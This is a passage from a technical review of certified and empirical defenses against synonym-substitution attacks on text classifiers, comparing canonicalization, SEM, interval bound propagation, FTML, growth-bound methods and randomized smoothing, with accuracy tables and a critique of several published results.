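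Whether the defense is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs an attacker has altered. A defense that lowers accuracy by $c$ points on ordinary inputs and raises it by $g$ points on attacked ones improves overall accuracy when the share of attacked inputs exceeds $c/(c+g)$. For the LSTM and the 35 rewrites, $c$ is 9.7 and $g$ is 50.1, so the break-even share is about 16 percent, compared with 20 percent for the random forest. A university that checks homework for plagiarism might see a smaller share of attacks than either, and the defense would then be worthwhile only if the university cares more about catching deliberate disguises than about avoiding ordinary mistakes.

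Malware detection gave a much better result. The 2022 experiments represent each Windows program by which of 22,761 system functions it calls. The normalizer replaces each of almost 2,000 groups of interchangeable functions with a single feature that records whether the program calls any function in the group. This is close to a synonym encoder, with function names in place of words.

An attacker can also add useless calls to a program, but can't remove the calls it needs without breaking it. Because this change works in only one direction, the detector combines merged groups with adversarial training against added calls. On unaltered files, it missed 5.0 percent of malware and wrongly flagged 11.9 percent of harmless programs. A detector with adversarial training but no merging missed 5.8 percent and wrongly flagged 12.1 percent, so merging did not measurably reduce accuracy here. Under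 attack, the detector with merging missed 5.5 percent of malware, while the one without it missed 27.9 percent. Evidently, knowing which of several equivalent functions a program uses adds little to the information in its other calls, even though a programmer's choice between equivalent loops helps a good deal in identifying the author.

### Measured losses on reviews, news and questions

The Synonym Encoding Method reduces accuracy less than program normalization does. The table shows the clean accuracy, in percent, that Wang and colleagues measured without and with the encoder.

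| Network | IMDB | AG's News | Yahoo! Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-CNN | 88.7 → 86.8 | 92.3 → 89.7 | 68.4 → 65.8 |
| LSTM | 87.3 → 86.8 | 92.6 → 90.9 | 71.6 → 69.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | 88.2 → 87.6 | 92.5 → 91.4 | 72.3 → 70.2 |
| BERT | 92.3 → 89.5 | 94.6 → 94.1 | 77.7 → 76.2 |

The losses range from 0.5 to 2.8 points. In the same experiments, networks trained with interval bound propagation lost more in every case.

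Bouri and Saoud later found similar losses with their own networks. On IMDB, the encoder lowered a CNN's accuracy from 89.7 to 87.6 percent and a Bi-LSTM's from 89.1 to 86.8. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN fell from 72.6 to 70.1 percent and the Bi-LSTM from 74.7 to 72.3. The Bi-LSTM's loss of 2.3 points on IMDB is well above the 0.6 points in the original experiments, so the smallest losses in the table may be partly due to chance or to how each group trained its networks. A typical loss of about two points fits both sets of results.

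The encoder raises overall accuracy even if attacks are uncommon. For BERT on IMDB, it lowers accuracy by 2.8 points on unattacked text and raises it by 64.8 points under the most damaging of the three attacks, so it breaks even when about 4 percent of inputs are attacked. On Yahoo! Answers, the break-even share is about 3 percent. These figures assume that the tested attacks are as strong as the ones a real attacker would use. If a stronger attack can flip many more of the encoded classifier's predictions, the gain shrinks and the break-even share rises.

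BERT loses the most accuracy of the four networks on IMDB and the least on both other datasets. It may pick up on finer differences in tone than the smaller networks do, and so lose more when the encoder removes those differences from film reviews. In a news article, it may be able to infer the topic from the surrounding words. The experiments do not test either explanation.

### Why entailment suffers more

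Jones and colleagues used the same typo encoder for all six tasks, so their results show more directly how the accuracy loss varies with the task. The table gives the points of clean accuracy BERT loses with the agglomerative typo clusters and with the much smaller clusters that protect against scrambled letters.

| Task | What the model decides | Loss, typo clusters | Loss, scrambled-letter clusters |
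|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is the review sentence positive? | 10.7 | 0.6 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| QNLI | Does the sentence answer the question? | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| RTE | Does one sentence follow from another? | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 15.5 | 8.4 |

The two entailment tasks, RTE and MNLI, lose the most accuracy with the scrambled-letter clusters. On RTE, BERT started at only 71.1 percent, and guessing would give about 50, so these clusters removed more than half of its advantage over guessing.

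These losses are not directly comparable with those of the Synonym Encoding Method. Typo clusters contain words that look alike but usually have unrelated meanings, and merging those should reduce accuracy more than merging synonyms. No one appears to have measured how much accuracy a synonym encoder would lose on the same six tasks. The differences between tasks are still informative because the clusters are the same in each column.

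The accuracy limit suggests one reason for the differences. In a long review, other words usually reveal the label, so merging two words changes few decisions. Suppose the "funny" and "silly" reviews contain a second clue that points to the right label 80 percent of the time, whichever word the review contains. A classifier that uses both clues is right in 86 percent of cases if it can tell the words apart and in 80 percent if it cannot, so merging lowers accuracy by 6 points instead of 8. If the second clue is right 90 percent of the time, merging does not lower accuracy, because the classifier can follow the second clue in every case.

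In entailment, the answer often depends on a single word, so the other words cannot make up for merging it. "The room was adequate" does not entail "The room was good". An encoder that puts all five hotel words in one cluster turns both sentences into "The room was good", and every sentence entails itself. The classifier must then treat this pair exactly like a pair of identical sentences, even though the correct answers differ.

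Small clusters can cause the same problem. The scrambled-letter encoder merges "trial" with "trail" and 1985 with 1895, since each is a scrambled version of the other. A review of a courtroom drama will probably contain enough other words to make up for the first merge. But if one sentence dates a company's founding to 1985 and another to 1895, the encoder removes the contradiction by making the dates identical.

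MRPC also involves sentence pairs, but BERT lost only 3.9 points there with the typo clusters and nothing with the scrambled-letter ones, perhaps because many of the pairs differ in enough places that no single word decides the answer. Accuracy can also fall on short texts, which contain fewer clues than full reviews. On SST-2, where each text is a single sentence, it fell 10.7 points with the large typo clusters.

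Topic classifiers can lose accuracy when the merged words belong to different subjects. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* lists the substitutes that counter-fitted vectors suggest for "team", which include "squad" and "group" but also "machine", "computers" and "devices". An encoder that merged all of these would treat a typical word from sports news like a typical word from technology news. These words are candidates for an attack, however, and the Synonym Encoding Method uses shorter lists with a distance limit, so its clusters may well keep them apart. The small losses on AG's News suggest that such mergers are rare, or that the rest of the article makes up for them.

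### Replacing random words as a test of harmlessness

Wang and colleagues considered the objection that a shared representative erases subtle differences in meaning, or merges words that are not synonyms in every context. To test whether this matters, they replaced a random 10 percent of the words in AG's News test articles with arbitrary dictionary words and measured the accuracy of an ordinary CNN without the encoder. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percent. They concluded that text classifiers tolerate this kind of interference and that the objection is not a serious problem for their method.

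The test does show that news articles contain redundant clues to their topic, so an article about a football match remains recognizable when a tenth of its words make no sense. In one way the test is harsher than merging, because the network was not trained on such damaged texts, whereas a network with the encoder is trained on encoded texts and can adapt to them.

But random replacement does a different kind of damage, because it changes each occurrence of a word independently. If an article contains three separate clues to its topic, the chance that all three disappear is one in a thousand. An encoder changes a word the same way everywhere, so if it merges two words that indicate different things about the label, that difference is lost from the whole collection. Random replacement also often affects words such as "the" and "of", which indicate little about the topic.

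The same CNN is far more sensitive to well-chosen changes. The genetic attack lowered its accuracy on AG's News from 92.3 to 36.0 percent using only synonyms. An average over random replacements is therefore a poor measure of how much a network relies on particular words.

The encoder's clean accuracy is better evidence because it directly measures the accuracy lost by merging. On AG's News, the CNN lost 2.6 points with the encoder, about as much as it lost when a tenth of the words in its input were replaced at random. That loss is small for most purposes, but the comparison hardly suggests that merging preserves everything useful.

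Both results are limited evidence about tasks that depend on fine distinctions. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method could be useful for other language tasks, but they tested it only on sorting reviews into positive and negative and on assigning texts to broad topics. A classifier can do both while ignoring most differences between near-synonyms. Suppose "good" and "excellent" each decide half of a set of hotel reviews, and that 85 percent of the "good" reviews and 95 percent of the "excellent" ones are positive. Merging the words loses no accuracy if the task is to find positive reviews. Now suppose the task is to find five-star reviews, which make up 20 percent of the "good" group and 70 percent of the "excellent" group. A classifier that can tell the words apart is right 75 percent of the time. After the merger, the best it can do is label every review as not five-star, which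 is right 55 percent of the time.

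## How canonicalization compares with certificates from bounds and sampling

Canonicalization gets its guarantee by mapping synonyms to the same input before they reach the network. Interval bound propagation (IBP) and randomized smoothing keep synonyms distinct, so one must try to prove for each text separately that no allowed swap changes the answer. Canonicalization is a limiting case of both, and several other defenses fall between it and these two methods.

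### Drawing a box around the substitutes

IBP carries a lower and an upper limit through the network in place of each single value. Jia and colleagues start with the word vectors. At each position in the text, they draw the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains the vectors of all the words the attacker may put there. If $\phi(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector of $w$, the box for the word $x_i$ runs from $\ell_j$ to $u_j$ in that coordinate:

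$$\ell_j = \min_{w \in B(x_i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_j = \max_{w \in B(x_i)} \phi(w)_j.$$

In the hotel reviews, an attacker can replace "nice" with "good" or "fine". Suppose word vectors have only two coordinates, with "good" at (1.0, 0.8), "nice" at (0.8, 0.4) and "fine" at (0.4, 0.2). The box runs from 0.4 to 1.0 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.8 in the second.

The box next passes through a linear layer, in which each unit computes a weighted sum $a \cdot v + b$ of the coordinates. The sum is largest when every positive weight meets an upper limit and every negative weight a lower limit. Its exact range over the box is $\mu \pm r$, where

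$$\mu = a\cdot\frac{\ell+u}{2} + b, \qquad r = |a|\cdot\frac{u-\ell}{2}.$$

Suppose one unit computes a score for "positive" as $2v_1 - v_2$ and another a score for "negative" as $-v_1 + v_2$. The box is centered at (0.7, 0.5) and extends 0.3 to either side in both coordinates. The positive score is therefore $0.9 \pm 0.9$, or between 0 and 1.8, and the negative score is $-0.2 \pm 0.6$, or between −0.8 and 0.4.

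A ReLU, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It never reverses the order of two numbers, so IBP only has to apply it to the lower and upper limits of each score. The positive score still lies between 0 and 1.8, and the negative score now lies between 0 and 0.4.

In the last step, a margin test, IBP subtracts the highest possible score of the wrong label from the lowest possible score of the right one. If the result is above zero, no allowed swap can change the prediction. Here the result is $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$, so IBP cannot certify the word.

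In fact, the network labels all three words positive. Its positive score is 1.2 for "good" and "nice" and 0.6 for "fine", and its negative score is zero for all three. The test fails because the box includes the corner (0.4, 0.8), where there is no word. IBP can therefore fail to certify a robust text, but it never certifies a text whose label an allowed swap can flip.

Every position in the text gets its own box, and the network combines the boxes in one pass, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of variants. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

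LSTMs and networks with attention also multiply values that both vary. The smallest and largest possible products of two ranges are among the four products of their endpoints. Jia and colleagues derive a similar rule for the softmax function, which turns scores into shares. But each rule treats its inputs as if they varied independently, so the ranges become wider than necessary, and the excess can grow from layer to layer. An LSTM processes text one word at a time, so it applies these rules many times in sequence. Jia and colleagues certified 63.0 percent of IMDB reviews with an LSTM and 74.2 percent with a CNN.

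### Training the network to pass the test

An ordinary network almost always fails the margin test, so Jia and colleagues train for it. From the final ranges they compute an upper limit on the worst-case loss, the training error under the most harmful combination of swaps. The training objective for each text is

$$(1-\kappa)\cdot\text{ordinary loss} + \kappa\cdot\text{upper limit on the worst-case loss},$$

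with $\kappa = 0.8$ on IMDB. They start with boxes of zero size and enlarge them gradually. With full-size boxes from the beginning, certified accuracy on the development data fell from 72.5 to 67.6 percent for the CNN, and from 68.8 to 46.6 percent for a simpler network that averages the word vectors.

This training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy from 89 to 81 percent. The network reached only 86 percent on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might help.

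They also deleted words outside the counter-fitted vocabulary from the reviews. Those words have no substitutes, so a network could otherwise have scored well on certified accuracy by relying on them alone.

The reviews that the genetic attack still flipped were mostly borderline cases. The IBP-trained CNN had been more than 70 percent confident in the right label for only 14 percent of them, compared with 92 percent for an ordinary CNN. Jia and colleagues report different accuracies under attack for the comparison networks in their proceedings abstract and their full text. The abstract gives 12 percent for ordinary training and 41 percent for training with randomly swapped copies, while the full text gives 8 and 35 percent. Both give 75 percent for IBP.

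### Canonicalization as a box of zero width

Now move "good" and "fine" closer to "nice" in the example and leave the rest of the network as it is.

| Position of "good" and "fine" | Positive score | Negative score | Lowest margin according to IBP | Lowest actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 to 1.8 | 0 to 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Halfway to "nice" | 0.6 to 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Same as "nice" | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

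Halving the distances is enough for a certificate. When all three words have the same vector, the box shrinks to a point and the bound is exact.

This holds for networks of any depth. If the lower and upper limits of every input to a layer are equal, then $r = 0$ and the layer's outputs have equal limits too. A ReLU keeps equal limits equal, the four products in the multiplication rule are equal, and so are the two limits of the softmax. The final range is therefore the single number that the network computes for the original text. IBP then certifies every text that the network classifies correctly, so certified, robust and clean accuracy are equal.

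Canonicalization is interval bound propagation (IBP) with boxes of zero width, because giving synonyms the same vector has the same effect as replacing them with one representative. The condition on the clusters is the same too, since every box is a point only if all the words in each connected component share a vector.

IBP training by itself moves synonyms part of the way toward a shared representation. Jia and colleagues put a trainable layer between the fixed GloVe vectors and the boxes, so the network can rearrange the word vectors before drawing boxes around them. Without this layer, or with the boxes drawn before it, they could not get a CNN above 52.2 percent certified accuracy on the development data. After IBP training, the layer had narrowed the boxes of 78.2 percent of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5 percent after ordinary training.

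The two methods can also work together. In a text encoded by the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), the box of a representative is a point, and only words at the border of a cluster have boxes with any width. IBP could then certify reviews with too many reachable encodings to check one by one. None of the experiments described here tested this combination.

### Overlapping substitution sets

IBP draws a separate box around each word, and these boxes can overlap. The box around "good" contains "nice", and the box around "nice" contains "fine", but the box around "good" may not contain "fine". The network can therefore give "good" and "adequate" different labels, both certified, even though a chain of swaps connects them through "nice" and "fine".

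Suppose the five hotel words lie on a line, with "adequate" at 0, "decent" at 1, "fine" at 2, "nice" at 3 and "good" at 4. As before, "good" and "nice" mean a positive review and the other words a negative one. A classifier that predicts "positive" above 1.5 is certified on "good" (box from 3 to 4), "nice" (2 to 4) and "adequate" (0 to 1). These words make up 80.6 percent of occurrences, which equals the robust accuracy of the best pair of clusters. With clusters, the designer has to find the right border and then check every reachable encoding, whereas IBP training searches for the border automatically.

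With IBP, the substitution sets can also depend on a word's position. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM to decide whether the first and last words of a short sequence are the same. The attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary, and the researchers certified all 1,000 test sequences. An encoder that treats each word the same way everywhere would have to merge the whole vocabulary, making the task impossible. Because the sets can vary by position, they can also depend on context. In their film review tests, Jia and colleagues allowed a swap only if a language model scored the resulting wording as plausible enough.

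### Pulling synonyms closer without merging them

Some methods move the word vectors of synonyms closer together, a middle ground between enclosing them in a wide box and mapping them all to a single point. Whether these methods give a guarantee depends on what the classifier does with the vectors.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, add the Embedding Interval Bound Constraint (EIBC) to the training objective. This term pulls synonyms together, which they prove makes the bounds tighter, and pushes other words apart so that the vectors still distinguish meanings. They combine it with IBP training, so a text must still pass the margin test, and the guarantee is as strong as that of ordinary IBP. Certified accuracy on IMDB rose from 76.73 to 84.78 percent. Clean accuracy on the same texts cannot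 be lower than certified accuracy, so it was at least 84.78 percent, compared with 81 percent for the original IBP-trained CNN. Loose bounds evidently caused much of the accuracy loss seen with IBP in 2019, and that accuracy could be recovered.

Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar term without IBP. Their method, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), adds the following penalty for each word $w$, where $S(w)$ is its list of synonyms, $N$ is a random sample of other words and $d$ is the distance between two word vectors:

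$$\frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w'\in S(w)} d(w,w')\ -\ \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{v\in N}\min\big(d(w,v),\alpha\big)\ +\ \alpha.$$

The first part pulls synonyms closer together, and the second pushes other words away until they are $\alpha$ apart. When Yang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which left only the first part, clean accuracy was lower than at any other setting. They explain that words with several senses then pull all their neighbors together, which is the same chaining that produces giant connected components.

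With both parts, the vectors can represent overlap between groups of words, which clusters cannot. For example, "substantial" belongs to two groups that are related but not really synonymous, and SEM has to assign it to one of them. After FTML training, the average distance from "substantial" was 0.0004 to the first group, 3.85 to the second and 6.69 to a third group with an unrelated meaning.

FTML does well against attacks. With it, BERT's accuracy on IMDB was 91.3 percent without an attack and between 80.0 and 83.1 percent under four different attacks. The vectors also work in other networks. An LSTM with ordinary training and frozen vectors from an FTML-trained CNN reached 80.2 percent under PWWS. But the method doesn't guarantee robustness. Synonym vectors 0.0004 apart still span a box, and nothing in the training limits how strongly the later layers react to a small difference. One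 would have to run IBP on the finished network to check whether its predictions can be certified.

It also needs a vector for every whole word, whereas BERT splits rarer words into pieces. Yang and colleagues therefore had to enlarge BERT's vocabulary from 30,522 entries to 59,734. Accuracy under PWWS fell when they added fewer whole words, to 64.7 percent in the smallest version. A canonicalizing encoder avoids this problem because it replaces words before BERT splits them.

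*Generalization to Mitigate Synonym Substitution Attacks* (Alshemali and Kalita, 2020) presents a method that finds the five words that affect the prediction most. For each of the five, it replaces only that word's vector with the average vector of the word's WordNet synonyms and records the prediction. It then takes a majority vote over these predictions.

This resembles canonicalization, except that the average leaves out the word itself. If "film" and "movie" are each other's only synonyms, they exchange vectors and stay as far apart as before. If each average included the word itself, and all the words in a group were synonyms of one another, they would all get the same vector. Even then the method would give no guarantee, because it would change only one word at a time, and a swap elsewhere in the text could alter which five words it selects.

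In Alshemali and Kalita's tests on IMDB, the defense raised a CNN's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 24.6 to 68.0 percent and its clean accuracy from 76.5 to 80.0 percent. However, their networks were weak to begin with. Other groups' CNNs reach almost 90 percent on IMDB, and their BERT model classified only 65.6 percent of unaltered AG's News articles correctly, compared with 94.6 percent in the SEM experiments. They also seem to have altered the texts before applying the defense. If so, the attacker never searched for swaps that fool the defended classifier.

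### Limits on how fast the output can change

Bouri and Saoud train networks to react less to any change in their input. For a network $F$ with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $F_i$, a growth bound matrix (GBM) contains a number $M_{ij}$ for each pair that is at least as large as the slope $|\partial F_i/\partial x_j|$ everywhere. If an attacker changes each input by $\delta_j$, then

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|.$$

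The training objective adds up all the $M_{ij}$ and penalizes the total.

In the two-coordinate example, the slopes of the positive score are at most 2 and 1, and those of the negative score are at most 1 in both coordinates. "Fine" differs from "nice" by 0.4 and 0.2, so the swap can lower the positive score by at most $0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0$ and raise the negative score by at most $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$. The margin for "nice" is 1.2, and this method cannot rule out a drop of 1.6, to −0.4. If the two words share a vector, every $\delta_j$ is zero and the bound on the change is zero, so canonicalization is again the extreme case.

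One could use the inequality to certify texts by comparing each text's margin with the largest change that the allowed swaps can cause. Neither Bouri and Saoud nor the follow-up work reports how many texts would pass. LSTMs pose a further problem because the matrix describes only a single step of the network. A swap early in a review affects the output through every later step, so a certificate for the whole review would have to chain the limits across steps.

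The follow-up by Bouri and colleagues, called S-GBT, also limits the curvature, meaning how fast the slopes themselves change. Its inequality has the same first term plus a second one:

$$|F_i(x+\delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|.$$

Bouri and colleagues describe the result as tighter certified robustness. But for a given network, the extra term can only loosen the limit, since the first term is already a valid limit. If penalizing curvature helps, it does so by changing the network that training produces.

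### Votes over random copies

Randomized smoothing takes a vote over altered copies of a text and certifies the text if the winning label's lead is too large for an attacker to overturn.

SAFER makes each copy by replacing words with random picks from their synonym pools. Suppose the pools of "film" and "movie" have 99 percent of their words in common. Swapping one for the other then changes the vote shares by at most 1 percentage point, because 99 percent of the copies could have come from either text. Twenty such swaps can shift the shares by up to $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18 points. If the two pools are identical, the swap cannot shift the vote at all, and the method is again canonicalization, with a random member of the cluster in place of the representative.

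RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them. Suppose it shows the classifier 4 random words of a 20-word text and hides the other 16. If the attacker has changed $d$ words out of $n$ and the classifier sees $s$, the chance that at least one changed word is visible is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{n-d}{s}\Big/\binom{n}{s}.$$

The attack does not affect any of the other copies. With two labels, the certificate therefore requires the correct label to win more than $50\% + \Delta$ of the vote. $\Delta$ is 20 percent for one changed word and 37 percent for two, so the correct label needs more than 70 percent of the vote in the first case and 87 percent in the second. For three changed words, $\Delta$ is 51 percent, so certification is impossible because it would require more than 100 percent of the vote.

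This certificate does not depend on a synonym list because it holds whatever the hidden words were. For the same reason, it also covers changing "good" to "bad". A classifier certified for one changed word must keep its prediction after that swap, even where the swap reverses the meaning of the review, which is unreasonable for short texts.

In *CluCERT*, Wang and colleagues fill the hidden positions in each altered copy with similar words and discard the copies whose meaning differs from the main group's. They certified ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies per input. On SST-2, a dataset of short film review sentences, the certificates covered 1.58 changed words on average, compared with 1.24 for RanMASK. On AG's News the averages were 3.51 and 2.78. Full canonicalization covers any number of changed words, but only if each is replaced with a listed synonym.

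Two steps in the method make its certificates weaker than they appear. Before certification, a language model shortens each text to its most important words. The certificate applies only to the shortened version, and a swap in the full text could change which words remain. The proof also assumes that two texts produce identical copies whenever all the changed words are hidden. This is true if the replacements for hidden words are chosen using only the visible words, but not if they are WordNet synonyms, which depend on the hidden words themselves.

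Bouri and Saoud compare several smoothing methods under TextFooler, using BERT and 500 IMDB reviews. Accuracy under attack was 9.5 percent for SAFER, 22.0 percent for RanMASK and 84.4 percent for Text-CRS, a smoothing method from 2024, compared with 10.3 percent for undefended BERT. SAFER's certificates cover only the swaps on its own lists, so its low score does not contradict them.

### Guarantees and costs side by side

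| Method | What it guarantees | Suitable networks | Cost | Must the allowed swaps be known? | Can substitution sets overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonicalization with whole components | One prediction for all variants of every text | Any | Ordinary training, one run per text | Yes | Only by merging them |
| SEM | One prediction for swaps within a cluster | Any | Ordinary training, one run per text | Yes | Some swaps stay uncovered |
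| IBP, with or without EIBC | The right label on all variants of each certified text | CNNs and LSTMs; bounds too loose for BERT | Slow training for LSTMs, one pass per certificate | Yes | Yes |
| FTML | Nothing | Any with word vectors | Up to three times slower training, one run per text | Yes, for training | Yes |
| Averaged synonym vectors | Nothing | Any with word vectors | Ordinary training, more than one run per word of text | Needs a thesaurus | Yes |
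| GBM and S-GBT | A limit on output change; no published count of certified texts | Needs a formula for each type | Faster training than IBP, one run per text | Only to certify a text | Yes |
| SAFER | A stable vote on each certified text, with high probability | Any | Many runs per text | Yes | Yes; more overlap helps |
| RanMASK | A stable vote for a limited number of changed words, with high probability | Any | Many runs per text | No | Makes no difference |

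Reports of IBP's training time differ widely. Jia and colleagues found that an epoch, one pass through the training data, took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Yang and colleagues measured 48 minutes per epoch instead of 1 for a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB. On Yahoo! Answers, they measured 953 minutes instead of 13 for the LSTM and 26 instead of 9 for a CNN. With SEM, the LSTM took 16 minutes per epoch on Yahoo! Answers, and the CNN took 9, as it did without a defense. Bouri and Saoud measured almost 5 minutes for IBP with a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB and 25 seconds for GBM. The differences probably reflect the software and hardware as much as the method, but IBP is consistently slowest on recurrent networks.

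### SEM against IBP

In the 2021 SEM experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained the three smaller networks with IBP. The table gives accuracy in percent, and its last two columns show the lowest accuracy across the greedy attack, PWWS and the genetic attack.

| Data and network | IBP, clean | SEM, clean | IBP, worst attack | SEM, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word-CNN | 78.6 | 86.8 | 71.5 | 66.4 |
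| IMDB, LSTM | 79.5 | 86.8 | 69.0 | 72.2 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 78.2 | 87.6 | 72.5 | 71.6 |
| AG's News, word-CNN | 89.4 | 89.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 86.3 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 85.0 |
| AG's News, Bi-LSTM | 89.1 | 91.4 | 75.5 | 87.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, word-CNN | 64.2 | 65.8 | 61.0 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 51.2 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 59.0 | 70.2 | 38.5 | 53.4 |

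SEM has higher clean accuracy in every row. Under attack, IBP is ahead on the CNN and SEM is mostly ahead on the recurrent networks, where IBP's bounds are looser and training is harder. With 200 texts per score, the differences on IMDB are too small to be conclusive, but SEM's lead on Yahoo! Answers with recurrent networks is clear, at 15 to 19 points.

These figures are accuracies under attack for both defenses. The original IBP-trained CNN's certified accuracy was almost as high as its accuracy under attack, so a stronger attack could hardly have done more damage. Nobody has computed a lower limit on SEM's accuracy, and a better search might find many more harmful swaps across cluster borders. IBP is therefore the safer choice where the two have equal scores.

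It is unclear which texts the scores cover. Wang and colleagues write that they attacked 200 correctly classified texts. The share of those texts that survived would leave out the network's ordinary mistakes, so it could not be compared with clean accuracy. The published SEM scores seem to correct for this. On Yahoo! Answers, all nine scores for the smaller networks equal the surviving share of 200 texts multiplied by clean accuracy. For the word-CNN under PWWS, for example, $160/200 \times 65.8 = 52.6$. The IBP scores look like plain shares of 200 texts, but these probably included misclassified ones. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2 percent of reviews with a clean accuracy of 81 percent, so if only correctly classified reviews had been attacked, more than 90 percent should have survived, not 72.

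Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,000 random test texts per dataset and allowed the attacker up to eight substitutes per word. SEM did worse against this attacker. On IMDB, BERT with SEM scored 72.3 percent under PWWS and 70.5 percent under the genetic attack, down from 89.3 percent under both in the 2021 experiments. Yang and colleagues, all three of whom had worked on SEM, explain that the earlier attacks used only four substitutes per word. BERT with SEM had therefore seemed nearly perfectly robust largely because the attacker was weak. The explanation also implies that the earlier attackers had shorter lists than the encoder, which used ten synonyms per word. If the distance limit was the same, every harmful swap in those earlier attacks was between words that the encoder had listed as synonyms but put in different clusters.

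Against the stronger attacker, IBP scores higher than SEM under PWWS on IMDB for both smaller networks, by 75.9 to 62.2 percent on the CNN and 67.5 to 61.9 percent on the bidirectional LSTM. It also scores higher on Yelp-5, a set of one-to-five-star business reviews, by 47.8 to 34.9 percent on the CNN. On Yahoo! Answers, SEM scores higher on the bidirectional LSTM, by 57.0 to 47.3 percent, and IBP leads by only a point on the CNN. Which defense is more robust depends on the network and the task, but SEM does better on unaltered text in every case.

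The EIBC result strengthens the case for IBP over SEM on IMDB. Its certified accuracy of 84.78 percent is a lower limit on robust accuracy, yet it is well above the upper limits of 62 to 64 percent that Yang and colleagues found for SEM on the CNN and the bidirectional LSTM. The exact figures are comparable only if the substitution sets match. SEM's clean accuracy of about 87 percent is at most two or three points higher than EIBC's. SEM remains much easier to use with large pre-trained models, for which IBP's bounds are still too loose.

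### The growth-bound results of 2025 and 2026

Bouri and Saoud (2025) and Bouri and colleagues (June 2026) report the highest robustness figures and call them certified. The table gives percent accuracy for a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB.

| Method | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| SEM | 86.8 | 61.9 | 63.7 | 62.2 |
| IBP | 77.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 67.6 |
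| FTML | 87.2 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| GBM | 89.6 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 84.3 |
| S-GBT, as published | 88.4 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| S-GBT, multiplied by clean accuracy | 88.4 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.7 |

The "certified robust accuracy" of 84.3 percent in the 2025 paper is GBM's accuracy under the particle swarm attack. The corresponding figure in the 2026 paper, 90.7 percent, is S-GBT's accuracy under the same attack, for a CNN on Yahoo! Answers. Both figures measure accuracy under one attack, so neither is a certified accuracy.

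The S-GBT scores in the table have another problem. Accuracy under attack is 92.4 percent, higher than the clean accuracy of 88.4 percent, although an attack cannot make a classifier more accurate on the same texts. Bouri and colleagues measure accuracy under attack only on 1,000 texts that the network classified correctly before the attack, so the network's ordinary mistakes don't lower that score.

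The rows for SEM, IBP and the undefended network follow a different rule. In both growth-bound papers and on both datasets, they exactly match the 2022 results of Yang and colleagues, who describe their 1,000 texts only as a random sample. IBP's score of 75.9 percent on the CNN also suggests that the texts were unfiltered. It is close to the certified 74.2 percent that Jia and colleagues found on unfiltered reviews, and filtering would have raised it above 90. Because the SEM figures that Bouri and Saoud report are identical to those of 2022, they are not an independent replication.

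Multiplying S-GBT's scores by its clean accuracy puts them on roughly the same scale as the others, as in the last row. S-GBT then does slightly worse than GBM under all three attacks. The change is larger on Yahoo! Answers, because the CNN trained with S-GBT gets only 63.3 percent of unaltered questions right. Its score drops from 90.7 percent to about 57, compared with 67.3 for GBM, so a reported gain of 23.4 points becomes a loss of about 10. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since the bidirectional LSTM scores at most 82.0 percent under PWWS in the tuning experiments but 86.1 in the main results.

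GBM's row has no such filter in the 2025 description, and its clean accuracy is excellent. However, neither growth-bound paper includes FTML, which appears in the same 2022 tables as the rows they reprint and beats GBM under PWWS and the genetic attack. GBM may also have faced different swaps from the reprinted defenses. Bouri and Saoud write that PWWS took its substitutes from WordNet and the particle swarm attack took its substitutes from HowNet, and GBM's scores under the two attacks differ by 7.5 points. The reprinted defenses score almost the same under every attack, as one would expect if all the attacks used the same counter-fitted lists.

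## Why the guarantee is only as good as the clusters

In the growth-bound experiments, robustness seemed to vary with the attacker's word list. Canonicalization depends on the list even more directly, because its proof covers only swaps between words in the same cluster. Clusters can leave out synonyms that an attacker uses. They can also join words that differ in meaning, which makes the classifier ignore some changes that should alter its answer. Adding words to the clusters helps cover more of the attacker's synonyms, but it usually also joins more words that differ in meaning and makes the classifier ignore more changes that matter.

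### Coverage

Let $S$ be the set of swaps that an attacker's word list allows. The coverage of a set of clusters is the share of those swaps that stay inside a cluster:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{(w,w')\in S : \pi(w)=\pi(w')\}|}{|S|}.$$

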